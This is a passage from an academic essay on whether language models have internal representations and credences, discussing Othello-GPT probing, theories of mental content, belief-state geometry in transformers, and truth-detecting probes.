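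A white disc that is not flipped is "mine" on White's turn and "yours" on Black's. If we code "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1, and Black's turn as +1 and White's as −1, a disc is black whenever the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can add these numbers but cannot multiply them, so it fails to identify whether a disc is black or white, even though the activations contain the information needed to work this out.

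The simpler code also allowed simpler edits. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they added the vector for "empty" to erase a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### One model of the board or many local rules

High probe accuracy is impressive only if the board is hard to predict by simpler means. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well the board can be predicted from a summary of which player placed each disc, ignoring every later flip. The summary predicted 80% of squares correctly, while Garg's linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, compared with 81% for the summary, so the activations carry information about flips.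 Garg adds that a summary with some rough rules about flips would score higher than 81%, which would narrow this gap.

Research from 2024, described by Millière and Buckner, suggests that Othello-GPT itself learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually right. Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of this in the second half of games, where the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes its representation of the board. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet edits to the board representation still worked at that stage, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, only some of which use its representation of the board.

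A state can be about a square even if the network arrives at it in a messy way. Someone might judge a friend's mood from many unrelated cues and still have a belief about that mood. The local rules would be a bigger problem if no single state combined their results. But Nanda and colleagues could make the network treat a square as a different colour by pushing its activations in one direction, which suggests that the network has such a state.

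Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's predictions depend on the board alone. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and the same continuations are then legal. The researchers sampled pairs of such sequences and looked for continuations that a network accepted after one sequence but not the other. A single such continuation counted as a failure for that board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that models that did well on earlier tests varied in coherence on these tests.

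This is a strict standard. If a network handles 99.9% of moves correctly and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in about 3% of 30-move continuations. A search through a hundred continuations would probably find a failure, even though the network tracks the board well.

A later test is harder to explain away. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) briefly trained Othello networks further on new tasks with randomly generated answers, then checked whether the networks used the board position to extend those answers to new games. A network that relied on the board would give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The networks predicted legal moves nearly 100% of the time but did poorly on this test.

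*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with a method that needs no labelled examples. The two results are compatible, because a network can represent the board and use that representation only to predict moves. Human vision seems to be more flexible, since what people learned about the direction of light in one task carried over to another.

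Poor performance on new tasks limits what we can say about an Othello network's abilities, but it does not rule out states about the board, which may still be right or wrong about the current game. In a comparable case imagined in *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026), two systems have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, but only one can draw a new map from reports about another environment. Both still have the first map, and they give the same answers to every question about it.

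### When a square has the wrong colour

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for an activation pattern in a language model to represent something. The pattern must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent it. The probes and edits are fairly good evidence that Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board and that the network uses that information.

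To test for misrepresentation, researchers need an error to trace. Suppose it is Black's turn, C4 and F4 are empty, and the two squares between them, D4 and E4, are white. Black cannot play F4 to capture E4, because the line has no black disc at its other end. Suppose also that White flipped D4 on the previous move, but the network still encodes it as black (strictly, as "mine"). A disc on F4 would trap E4 if D4 were black, so the network predicts the illegal move F4. If researchers correct the state for D4 and the network stops predicting F4, they have traced the illegal move to that state.

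Errors of this kind are plausible, since Li and colleagues found signs of a lag before the network registers a change of colour. Garg found that the network made 34 illegal predictions in 58,992 positions. These were much more common, at 1.3%, after a player had no legal move and had to pass. The lists of moves do not mark passes, so the network may lose track of whose turn it is, which would swap "mine" and "yours" on every square.

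Even a successful correction would show that the state caused an illegal move, but not that the state was false. It was false only if it meant that D4 was black. Perhaps it meant "D4 is black, or is white after a misleading sequence of moves". In that case it was true, and the later layers made the mistake by responding as if D4 were black. Theories of content are meant to settle which meaning is correct.

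**Informational theories** say that a state represents what it carries information about. Suppose D4 is black in 400 of 1,000 positions, and the state occurs in all 400 and in 8 others where D4 is white after a misleading sequence. When the state occurs, the probability that D4 is black is 400/408, or about 98%. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain. By that standard, the state carries the information that D4 is "black or misleadingly white", but not that it is black.

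A looser standard requires only that the state make what it represents more probable. The state raises the probability that D4 is black from 40% to 98%, but it also raises the probability that D4 is misleadingly white from 0.8% to 2%. So the looser standard allows the correct meaning but doesn't rule out the others.

Jerry Fodor proposed a way to choose between them. Cleverly painted mules can make someone think of zebras, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped producing the thought, the mules would stop too, but zebras would still produce it if the mules stopped. Similarly, misleading white discs might produce the "black" state only because black discs do. Whether this is true of Othello-GPT depends on its mechanism. If one local rule responds to the misleading sequences and others respond to black discs, the misleading cases might not depend on the black ones.

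**Teleosemantic theories** explain a state's content by its function. In Ruth Millikan's version, the content is the condition that explains how the systems that use that state succeeded during the history that selected it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a suitable kind of selection. Like evolution, it keeps what works, although it adjusts weights to reduce errors, whereas evolution relies on random mutation.

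The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the next move. Suppose nine moves are legal and equally likely. A network that correctly encodes D4 as white gives each of them a probability of 1/9, for a penalty of ln 9, or 2.20. If it wrongly encodes D4 as black, it spreads its probability evenly over ten moves, including the illegal F4, and the penalty is ln 10, or 2.30. Training therefore worked against the "black" state when D4 was white. It kept the state because of the cases where D4 was black, so on this theory the state means that D4 is black and is false when D4 is white.

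Teleosemantic theories also have trouble choosing between meanings. When a toad snaps at a fly, its brain state might represent a fly or merely a small, dark, moving object, because evolution could have selected it for detecting either. Similarly, training might have selected the D4 state for indicating that F4 is a legal move rather than that D4 is black. But a disc on D4 can affect captures in several directions, and editing the network's state for a single square brought nearly all its predicted moves into line with the altered board. If the state means "D4 is black", that explains all these effects rather than just the legality of F4.

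**Structural theories** say that a system of states represents a domain when relations among the states correspond to relations in the domain, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. Othello-GPT has some such structure. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, neighbouring squares on the board tended to be neighbours in the plot. On a structural theory, the network makes an error when a state differs from the part of the board it maps to.

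But the network's states can be mapped onto the board in more than one way. If you turn an Othello board through 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every legal game is still legal, but D4 moves to E5. The states fit the turned board just as well, so structure alone cannot determine whether the faulty state is about D4 or E5. The connection between tokens and squares can determine this, because each token appears in the training lists when a disc is placed on the square it names. Nicholas Shea's theory combines these approaches by requiring that a system exploit a correlation or a shared structure to perform the functions it acquired through selection or learning.

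This sort of combination seems to me the most convincing account of Othello-GPT. Information connects the state to D4, and training explains why misleading cases are errors.

Instrumentalists could reply that "the network has D4 down as black" is just a convenient summary of an activation pattern and its effects. This is harder to maintain than it was for pea plants, because researchers found a specific physical state, changed it, and correctly predicted the new moves, even on boards that could not have occurred in the network's training. An instrumentalist can accept these results and still deny that the network has credences. The move list determines the colour of every square, and the experiments don't show that the network has a degree of confidence in any of those colours. The probes produce probabilities for black, white and empty, but those probabilities belong to the probes rather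 than the network.

Interpretationists have less basis for ascribing beliefs to Othello-GPT. They ascribe beliefs and desires together to make sense of what an agent does. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves and doesn't try to win, so it has little behaviour for beliefs and desires to explain.

### Boards or strings of moves

The network received only tokens, so its states might be about sequences of tokens and not about boards. This is a version of the grounding objection, which says that a system trained only on symbols cannot connect them to anything outside. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate it with a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but when one of them describes a newly invented catapult, Bender and Koller argue, it has no idea what the message is about.

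Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. One is that causal chains can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes activations in a language model. The other is that representation doesn't require a direct causal link. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer reading and a coming storm, and the reading represents the storm even though neither causes the other.

These replies apply unevenly to Othello. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, where the chain leads back to people moving discs. A computer generated the 20 million random games, and no one ever played them. For those games, the chain leads back at most to the program's own record of the board, which it needed to pick legal moves, so any board that Othello-GPT represents would be an abstract one.

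Goldstein and Levinstein themselves observe that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some sequences of moves and forbids others. Perhaps "D4 is black" then describes a property of the sequence itself, as "the subject is plural" describes a property of a sentence. On this reading, the state means that the sequence is one after which D4 counts as black.

The impossible boards count somewhat against this reading. After those edits, the network's predictions fitted a board that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so its states made sense together as a description of a board but not of any legal sequence.

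However, the choice between the two readings doesn't affect whether the state is accurate. The moves determine the board, so the state is false in the same games on either reading. In the example, D4 is white, so the state is false whether it represents D4 as black or represents the sequence as one after which D4 counts as black.

The choice matters much more for models trained on ordinary text, because text can be wrong about the world. Suppose most web pages named the wrong director for *Fight Club*. A state about what people write could then be accurate while a state about the film was inaccurate. We can't learn from Othello-GPT which kind of state a chatbot has.

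Millière and Buckner note that predicting the next token seems to select for states that track text. But they also describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training can select for states that track the world, since human raters prefer factually correct answers. This argument fits the teleosemantic account of the Othello errors, but it depends on raters knowing the facts, because training also favours any popular mistakes they reward.

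### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meanings on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models have none. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", what they say depends on whether they mean the animal or the sports equipment. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety they are speaking.

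Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and any set of them could have had countless different meanings. Conventions narrow these down, but in their view a speaker's intentions are needed to determine which conventions apply.

Millikan's theory suggests a different answer. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argued in 2024 that we should judge a model's outputs by theories of what makes words, rather than mental states, meaningful. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular speaker. On Millikan's account, they have functions because of what earlier uses of them achieved. Grindrod thinks a model can produce words with those functions even if it has no mental states.

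Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can sometimes borrow a meaning, as when someone overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat was meant. But in their example the original speaker's intention still settles the meaning, and they think such cases are rare. A language model combines words from many speakers, so often no single speaker's intention could settle what an ambiguous sentence means. Grindrod's approach seems more plausible for words with one established use than for sentences like the one about the bat.

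Whether a network's sentences are meaningful doesn't settle whether it has accurate or inaccurate internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. That person has beliefs whether or not the sentences mean anything when read this way. Conversely, if Grindrod is right, a model's sentences could be meaningful even if nothing inside it represented the world.

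One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premises does bear on internal states. They say that models trained purely on text have no information about the things that words refer to, and so cannot intend to refer to them. Othello-GPT shows that training on symbols alone can give a network information about something the symbols never describe. The Othello board is a special case because the moves completely determine its state, whereas no amount of text determines what is stuck in a window. But text can still be evidence about such things, and an informational theory requires only that a state carry evidence, which need not be conclusive.

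Their conclusion would apply more directly to chatbots' statements about their own confidence. If a model's outputs are meaningless, a reply of "75%" does not literally report a credence. It could still be evidence of one, just as a barometer reading is evidence of a storm.

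## Transformers that infer the hidden source of a sequence

Othello-GPT could work without degrees of confidence, because the list of moves determines the colour of every square. Researchers have also trained and tested networks on sequences that leave doubt about what produced them. They can calculate how confident an ideal reasoner would be at each step, then check whether a network's activations contain the same numbers. The activations often do, which is the strongest evidence so far that neural networks encode probabilities internally.

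### Hidden states and the update rule

A hidden Markov process is a machine that is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and then moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that cycles through three states in order: S0, S1 and SR. It emits 0 in S0, 1 in S1, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability in SR.

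Suppose an observer knows how the machine works but starts watching at a random moment, and so has a credence of 1/3 in each state. The first token is 0. The machine may have been in S0, which always emits 0, or in SR, which emits 0 half the time, but not in S1. These possibilities get weights of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A machine that was in S0 is now in S1, and one that was in SR is now in S0, so the observer should have a credence of 2/3 in S1 and 1/3 in S0. If the next token is 1, the machine must have been in S1, because S0 never emits 1, so the observer can be certain that it is now in SR.

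The same method works for any hidden Markov process. Let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that a machine in state *i* emits the observed token and moves to state *j*. Then

weight of *j* = sum over all *i* of (old credence in *i* × *T*(*i*, *j*))

new credence in *j* = weight of *j* / sum of all the weights

Shai and colleagues call the resulting set of credences a belief state. It is the posterior over the machine's hidden states, and it determines the best possible predictions of every later token.

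| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Three of these posteriors give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the one after it. Researchers can therefore test whether a network encodes the posterior or only the next-token probabilities.

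The 2/3 probability assigned to S1 after a 0 is a credence rather than a chance, because the machine is already in either S0 or S1. If it is in S0, this credence has a Brier penalty of 0.44, even though it was the right response to the evidence. A network's number could also be wrong by differing from the posterior.

### Posteriors in the residual stream

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each posterior is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Each token moves the points in the triangle by a different fixed rule. Because the same three rules apply again and again, the possible posteriors form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself.

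The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next token, recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream after the last layer, and used linear regression to look for combinations of those numbers that matched the posteriors. They recovered a close copy of the fractal. They had not given the network a description of the process or its states.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive pattern from activations that have little to do with posteriors, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%, the error was about the same. When they paired each sequence with the posterior for a different sequence, the target was still the same fractal, but the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which suggests that it does not come from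 the network's design.

The recovered pattern shows that the network encodes more than the most likely state, because its activations vary with small differences in credence, such as that between 0.6 and 0.7. If it encoded only the most likely state, its activations would fall into three clusters, one for each corner.

The evidence for coherence is how closely each recovered number matches the correct posterior, which the regression does not guarantee. The fact that the numbers add up to 1 is not evidence, because linear regression always gives outputs that add up to 1 if its targets do.

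Shai and colleagues used another process to separate posteriors from next-token predictions. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers used regression to recover the network's representations of these posteriors, then measured the distances between the representations. Distances between the true posteriors fit these measurements with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, while differences in next-token predictions gave only 0.31.

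The comparison somewhat favored the posteriors, because they were the regression's targets. But if the activations had carried only next-token predictions, no regression could have separated posteriors that share a prediction. The separation appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers, not in any single layer. They had expected the last layer to lose it, since that layer only has to produce the next token.

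Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict the next token keeps information about later ones because any difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference in some next token. This explains recurrent networks well, since they pass a single state from each step to the next and can't recover what they drop. A transformer has less need to keep a running summary because it can look back at the earlier tokens. In 2024, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the three-digit process perfectly without encoding the posteriors in a form that linear regression can recover. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee such an encoding, and the fact that training produces one is a discovery about trained networks.

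### Updating without a running tally

The update rule takes one token at a time, and a token's effect depends on the tokens before it. In the zero-one-random process, a 1 at the start leaves a credence of 1/3 in S0, but a 1 after a 0 makes SR certain. Attention handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. Roughly speaking, a single attention layer computes a contribution from each earlier token and adds the contributions together, so it cannot apply the updates in order.

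Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, that a transformer's first attention layer carries out a partial version of Bayesian updating that it can do in parallel, and that later layers refine the result. They predicted both the pattern of attention and the geometry of the activations in detail by building the limits of attention into the equations for optimal prediction. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, described the fractals in the intermediate activations as distinct from those of an ideal predictor, though closely related to them.

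A simpler method can also be enough. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process. The model attended mostly to the last few tokens, and its output almost exactly matched that of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

This matters for the dispute between Rescorla and Block. A transformer that works out its answer afresh from recent tokens does not implement Bayesian inference in Block's sense, because no earlier posterior serves as its prior. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether their networks perform Bayesian updating.

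A credence does not have to come from Bayesian updating. A doctor who rereads the whole file before each appointment, instead of adjusting last week's opinion, still has some degree of confidence in a diagnosis. The experiments give stronger evidence that transformers have states resembling posteriors than that they reach those states by Bayesian inference.

### A language model that infers a bell curve

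All these networks were trained on one artificial process, but pretrained language models can also pick up the pattern in a sequence that appears only in their prompt, without any change to their weights. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2, a small model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has one token for every number from 0 to 999, so its token probabilities form a curve over those numbers. After about 100 numbers, this curve closely matched the distribution they were drawn from.

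The researchers then compared activations for lists with different means and spreads. As the mean rose from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve, and as the standard deviation rose from 20 to 200, they moved along another. Both paths, which the researchers call manifolds, bend considerably. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 did worse the further along the first path the researchers applied it.

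A common way to steer a model is to subtract its average activations in one condition from those in another and add some fraction of the difference. Because the path bends, this straight-line shift can move the activations off the path. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway towards those for a mean of 700. The output was centred on 500, as expected, but was much wider than the original bell curve. When they moved the activations along the curved path instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

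The result calls for caution in interpreting interventions on credences in general. If researchers try to change one quantity and another changes too, this doesn't show that the model treats the two as connected, because the intervention may have pushed its activations into a region that no prompt would produce.

### Best guess or distribution

Most of the spread in Llama's output comes from variation among the numbers themselves, so the output should not be treated as a set of credences about their mean. Someone who is certain that the mean is 500 still expects individual numbers to vary with a standard deviation of 100. Uncertainty about the mean adds very little once there is plenty of data. After *n* numbers, an ideal observer who knows the spread but began with no opinion about the mean should predict the next number with a variance of 100² + 100²/*n*, which gives a standard deviation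 of 112 after four numbers and 100.5 after a hundred. After a hundred numbers, a model with a posterior over the mean and a model with only a best guess would therefore give almost the same output.

The two can differ in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose someone predicts the flips of a coin and starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The ideal probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). This is 0.6 both after two heads and one tail and after five heads and three tails. One more head should raise it to 0.67 in the first case but only to 0.64 in the second. A system that stored only its best guess of 0.6 could not distinguish the two cases.

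Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained small recurrent networks on 14 kinds of task, including coins of this sort, with a new coin in every episode. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, so their states must have contained more than a best guess. A best guess and a count of the flips would be enough, but those two numbers determine the entire posterior over the coin's bias, as a parametric code in neurons would.

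An instrumentalist's objection that a count of flips is merely a count is less convincing for the tasks in which the networks had to choose between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose one machine has paid out once in two tries and the other five times in ten. The best estimate is 0.5 for both, but an ideal player tries the less familiar machine, because there is more to learn about it and that knowledge may improve later choices. The trained networks earned about as much as ideal players. This suggests that they made sensible use of something that plays the role of low confidence.

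The equivalent test for Llama would compare two states that encode the same mean and spread, and check whether a new number shifts one further than the other. Until someone runs this test, the bell-curve experiment is good evidence that the model estimates the mean and spread of the data, but weaker evidence that it has credences about the mean. The work on Mess3 does not have this problem, because the hidden state there is one of three alternatives and the activations encode how likely each one is.

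### Altered priors in networks with fixed weights

Rescorla's argument from altered priors might also apply to networks, because Sarfati and colleagues found an apparent case of revision. They gave Llama 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The model's predictions quickly centred on 700. The spread of these predictions widened at the switch and returned to normal after about 300 tokens.

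An observer who assumed the source never changes would respond much more slowly. After 300 numbers from the new source, this observer would expect a mean of (1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 = 392, with a standard deviation of about 196. Llama's faster response is not a mistake, since anyone who thinks sources sometimes change should discount old data. But this makes the Bayesian interpretation hard to test, because with enough freedom to choose the prior, we can describe almost any response as rational.

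A simpler mechanism could also produce the response. Suppose the model relies only on a window of recent numbers. When a tenth of the window still comes from the old source, the mean of the window is 660, most of the way to 700, but its standard deviation is still 156. The centre would seem to settle before the spread, even though nothing in the model had detected a change of source.

Sarfati and colleagues also alternated between the two sources in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and Llama adapted faster after the later switches. A fixed window can't explain this speedup. A realist can say that the model had come to expect switches, much as people in the distance experiments came to expect the session's average. But attention could also explain it, because once the prompt contains an earlier run of numbers around 700, the model can draw on that run as soon as similar numbers return. Researchers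 could separate the two explanations by switching to a mean the model has not seen, such as 500. If the model has a general expectation of switches, it should still adapt faster, but looking back at old runs should not help.

Another problem with applying Rescorla's argument to networks is that their training may reward them for revising their predictions in exactly this way, whereas the people in the distance experiment got almost no feedback. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks on many different coins, and any network that failed to adapt to a new coin would have received a high penalty. Instrumentalists then have the principled explanation that Rescorla says they lack.

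This explanation leaves open what training stored. It cannot have been a list of answers, because there are more than two million possible sequences of up to 20 flips, far too many for a network with layers of 32 units to store separately. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, which can take 231 combinations. In the examples Mikulik and colleagues illustrate, networks trained on episodes of 20 steps also continued to predict well for 30. Training therefore seems to have produced a general procedure that summarises the evidence so far. If a realist claims only that some internal state plays the role of a posterior, explaining how training produced that state does not refute the claim, since evolution and learning presumably explain how people came to have their credences too.

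Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states directly. They trained a separate network to translate each state of a trained agent into a state of the ideal one, and checked whether the ideal agent would produce the same output from the translated state. This worked well, but translation in the opposite direction was sometimes less accurate. An ideal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the totals matter. The researchers suspect that a trained network often has different states for the two sequences, so the ideal state would have more than one possible translation.

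This extra detail doesn't count against a network having credences, since a person can also remember the order of the flips. It also isn't inevitable. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that agents came closer to the ideal states in a slot-machine task when they had components for prediction.

In another, more troubling comparison, the states of untrained networks often matched the ideal states about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network tends to enter a different state after every sequence, and so preserves a complete record of the input. The translator can then compute the posterior from that record, as a probe might compute an Othello board from a stored list of moves. The evidence that trained networks draw conclusions from their input therefore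 has to come from their nearly ideal predictions and choices.

### Posteriors that a model does not use

Pretrained language models show the same gap between what researchers can decode and what a model uses. Dai and colleagues prompted 12 open models with sequences from hidden Markov processes. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process. In one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, the researchers could decode the posterior over hidden states almost perfectly from nearly every layer.

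They then ran the model on one sequence and replaced its activations at the latest token with those from another sequence, whose posterior favoured a different state. In later layers, the replacement shifted the model's predictions to fit the second sequence, even when they changed only the part of the activations that their probe could read. In the first three layers, for a process with noisy tokens and slowly changing states, the replacement had no such effect, even when they replaced all the activations at that position. Later layers still have access to the earlier tokens, so they may have recomputed the answer. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the posterior was just as easy to decode, but no intervention had the predicted effect.

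Even the successful interventions can be interpreted as changing either the posterior or the probabilities for the next token. The processes had four hidden states and four tokens, so the posterior and these probabilities generally determine each other, and changing one also changes the other. Dai and colleagues also found that another quantity, a prediction of the next token from the last few, had the strongest effect across the processes they compared. They conclude that language models approximate ideal inference by relying on recent tokens, even where using more of the sequence would give better predictions.

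To separate credences about hidden states from next-token predictions, researchers need parts of the posterior that affect later tokens but not the next one. Daniel Balcells and colleagues (2026) studied such parts in open language models. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Balcells's team found that the models reconstruct posteriors from the prompt, retain these parts and use the posteriors causally. This makes it less likely that the decoded posteriors are only next-token predictions.

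Li, Zheng and colleagues examined what happens to a posterior when further training makes part of it irrelevant. They pretrained small transformers on processes whose hidden state has two components, then trained them to choose tokens for a reward that depended on only one component. Suppose tokens A and B would both earn the reward, and the pretrained network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2 because of what the earlier tokens reveal about the other component. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal trained network raises both probabilities but keeps their ratio at 3 to 1, so it still uses its information about the irrelevant component to choose between tokens that earn the same reward.

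Supervised training on examples has no such protection. If the person who wrote the examples chose between A and B regardless of the earlier tokens, the network learns to do the same. After this training, the researchers could decode the relevant information 98% as well as before, but the network's choices were only 15% as sensitive to it. A network trained with the penalty earned the same reward and kept its full sensitivity.

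The network still relied on this information to predict ordinary tokens, so it affected one kind of output but not another. A realist can compare this to a person who is confident of something but follows a rule that makes it irrelevant to the decision at hand. The comparison is fair only if the state still affects something else, as it did here. The experiment also shows why a chatbot's replies might not reflect a posterior that its base model had learned. In three pairs of Qwen models, researchers could decode posteriors as accurately, or almost as accurately, after post-training as before.

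### The world or the source of the text

A network that encodes a posterior over hidden states is trained only on tokens, so what the posterior is about is unclear. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can produce the same sequences. For example, a machine with two identical copies of S1, chosen between by a coin toss, would emit the same tokens as the original. Training on those tokens could not teach a network which machine produced them. At most, its credences can be about the differences between states that affect future tokens. One could equally describe them as credences about the future tokens. As with Othello-GPT, the choice between these descriptions doesn't affect whether the state is accurate in these experiments.

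The tokens in ordinary text depend on who is writing as well as on what the writing describes. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai give the example of the opening words "Do not make", which could come from a Reddit comment or an instruction manual. They compare identifying the source to guessing which of two coins someone is tossing. If one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 40%, the sequence heads, tails, heads has a probability of 0.128 with the first coin and 0.096 with the second. Someone who began with equal credences should now be 0.57 confident that it is the first coin.

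In one experiment, a transformer was trained on sequences from two versions of Mess3, without any marking of which version produced each sequence. An ideal observer has to infer both which version is running and what state it is in. Linear regression recovered the full posterior from the trained network with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The untrained network's score shows that a moderate R² can come from information about the input that any network would preserve.

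Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a similar idea on text closer to English. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents and, at every token, pushed its activations in one of eight directions. A hidden process chose the direction, usually keeping the same one and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the documents alone and probed it for an ideal observer's posterior over the eight directions.

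The probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which was given both the process and the model that wrote the text. A control network trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the direction in the text, and only the difference of 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of which direction tends to follow which. The two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where that knowledge doesn't help. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses this information.

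In Jerpelea's experiment, the posterior is about the writer, not anything the documents describe. A chatbot's network could have many accurate states of this kind, whether or not it has credences about the subject of the text.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a story to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by their token probabilities, and called the result the model's belief. Probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone, before any question about emotions. The distances between emotions in the ratings also correlated strongly with those in the activations (*r* = 0.92). Steering the activations towards sadness raised the ratings for sadness and anger and lowered those for happiness.

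These results suggest that the model tracks the mood of a story and uses that information when it answers. But a rating of 5 out of 10 for sadness is not a credence of 0.5, since a reader can be certain that a story is moderately sad. The average rating also hides any uncertainty the model has, because a model that gives all its probability to 5 gets the same score as one that splits it evenly between 0 and 10. Researchers looking for credences in this experiment would have to examine how the model distributes its probability across the ratings. Any credences they found would be about the mood of a fictional text, and could be accurate even though the events in the story never happened.

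## Probes that sort true statements from false ones

In the experiments with hidden processes, researchers could calculate the correct posterior and look for it inside the network. They cannot do this for the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, because nobody knows what probability an ideal reasoner would assign it based on the trillions of words in a model's training text. But researchers do know that the claim is true, so they have looked for a feature of the activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject.

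Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give a reason to expect an internal marker of truth. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe the claim as an old misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss the other planets. A network can therefore predict the next words better if it represents whether a sentence is true.

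### Learning from labels

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They ran each statement through a language model, recorded the activations in one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the statement was true. To stop this classifier from learning facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with one language model and 83% with another.

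The same classifier, trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, reached only 54% accuracy, so the classifier was not supplying the knowledge itself. Asking the first language model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, also produced only 54%. The model's activations seemed to carry information about truth that was missing from its answers. Accuracy varied by topic, though, from 81% on cities to 61% on animals in that model's best layer.

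### Learning from consistency

A classifier of this kind needs statements that people have already labelled. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". A probe gives each text a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to reduce this penalty, averaged over all the pairs:

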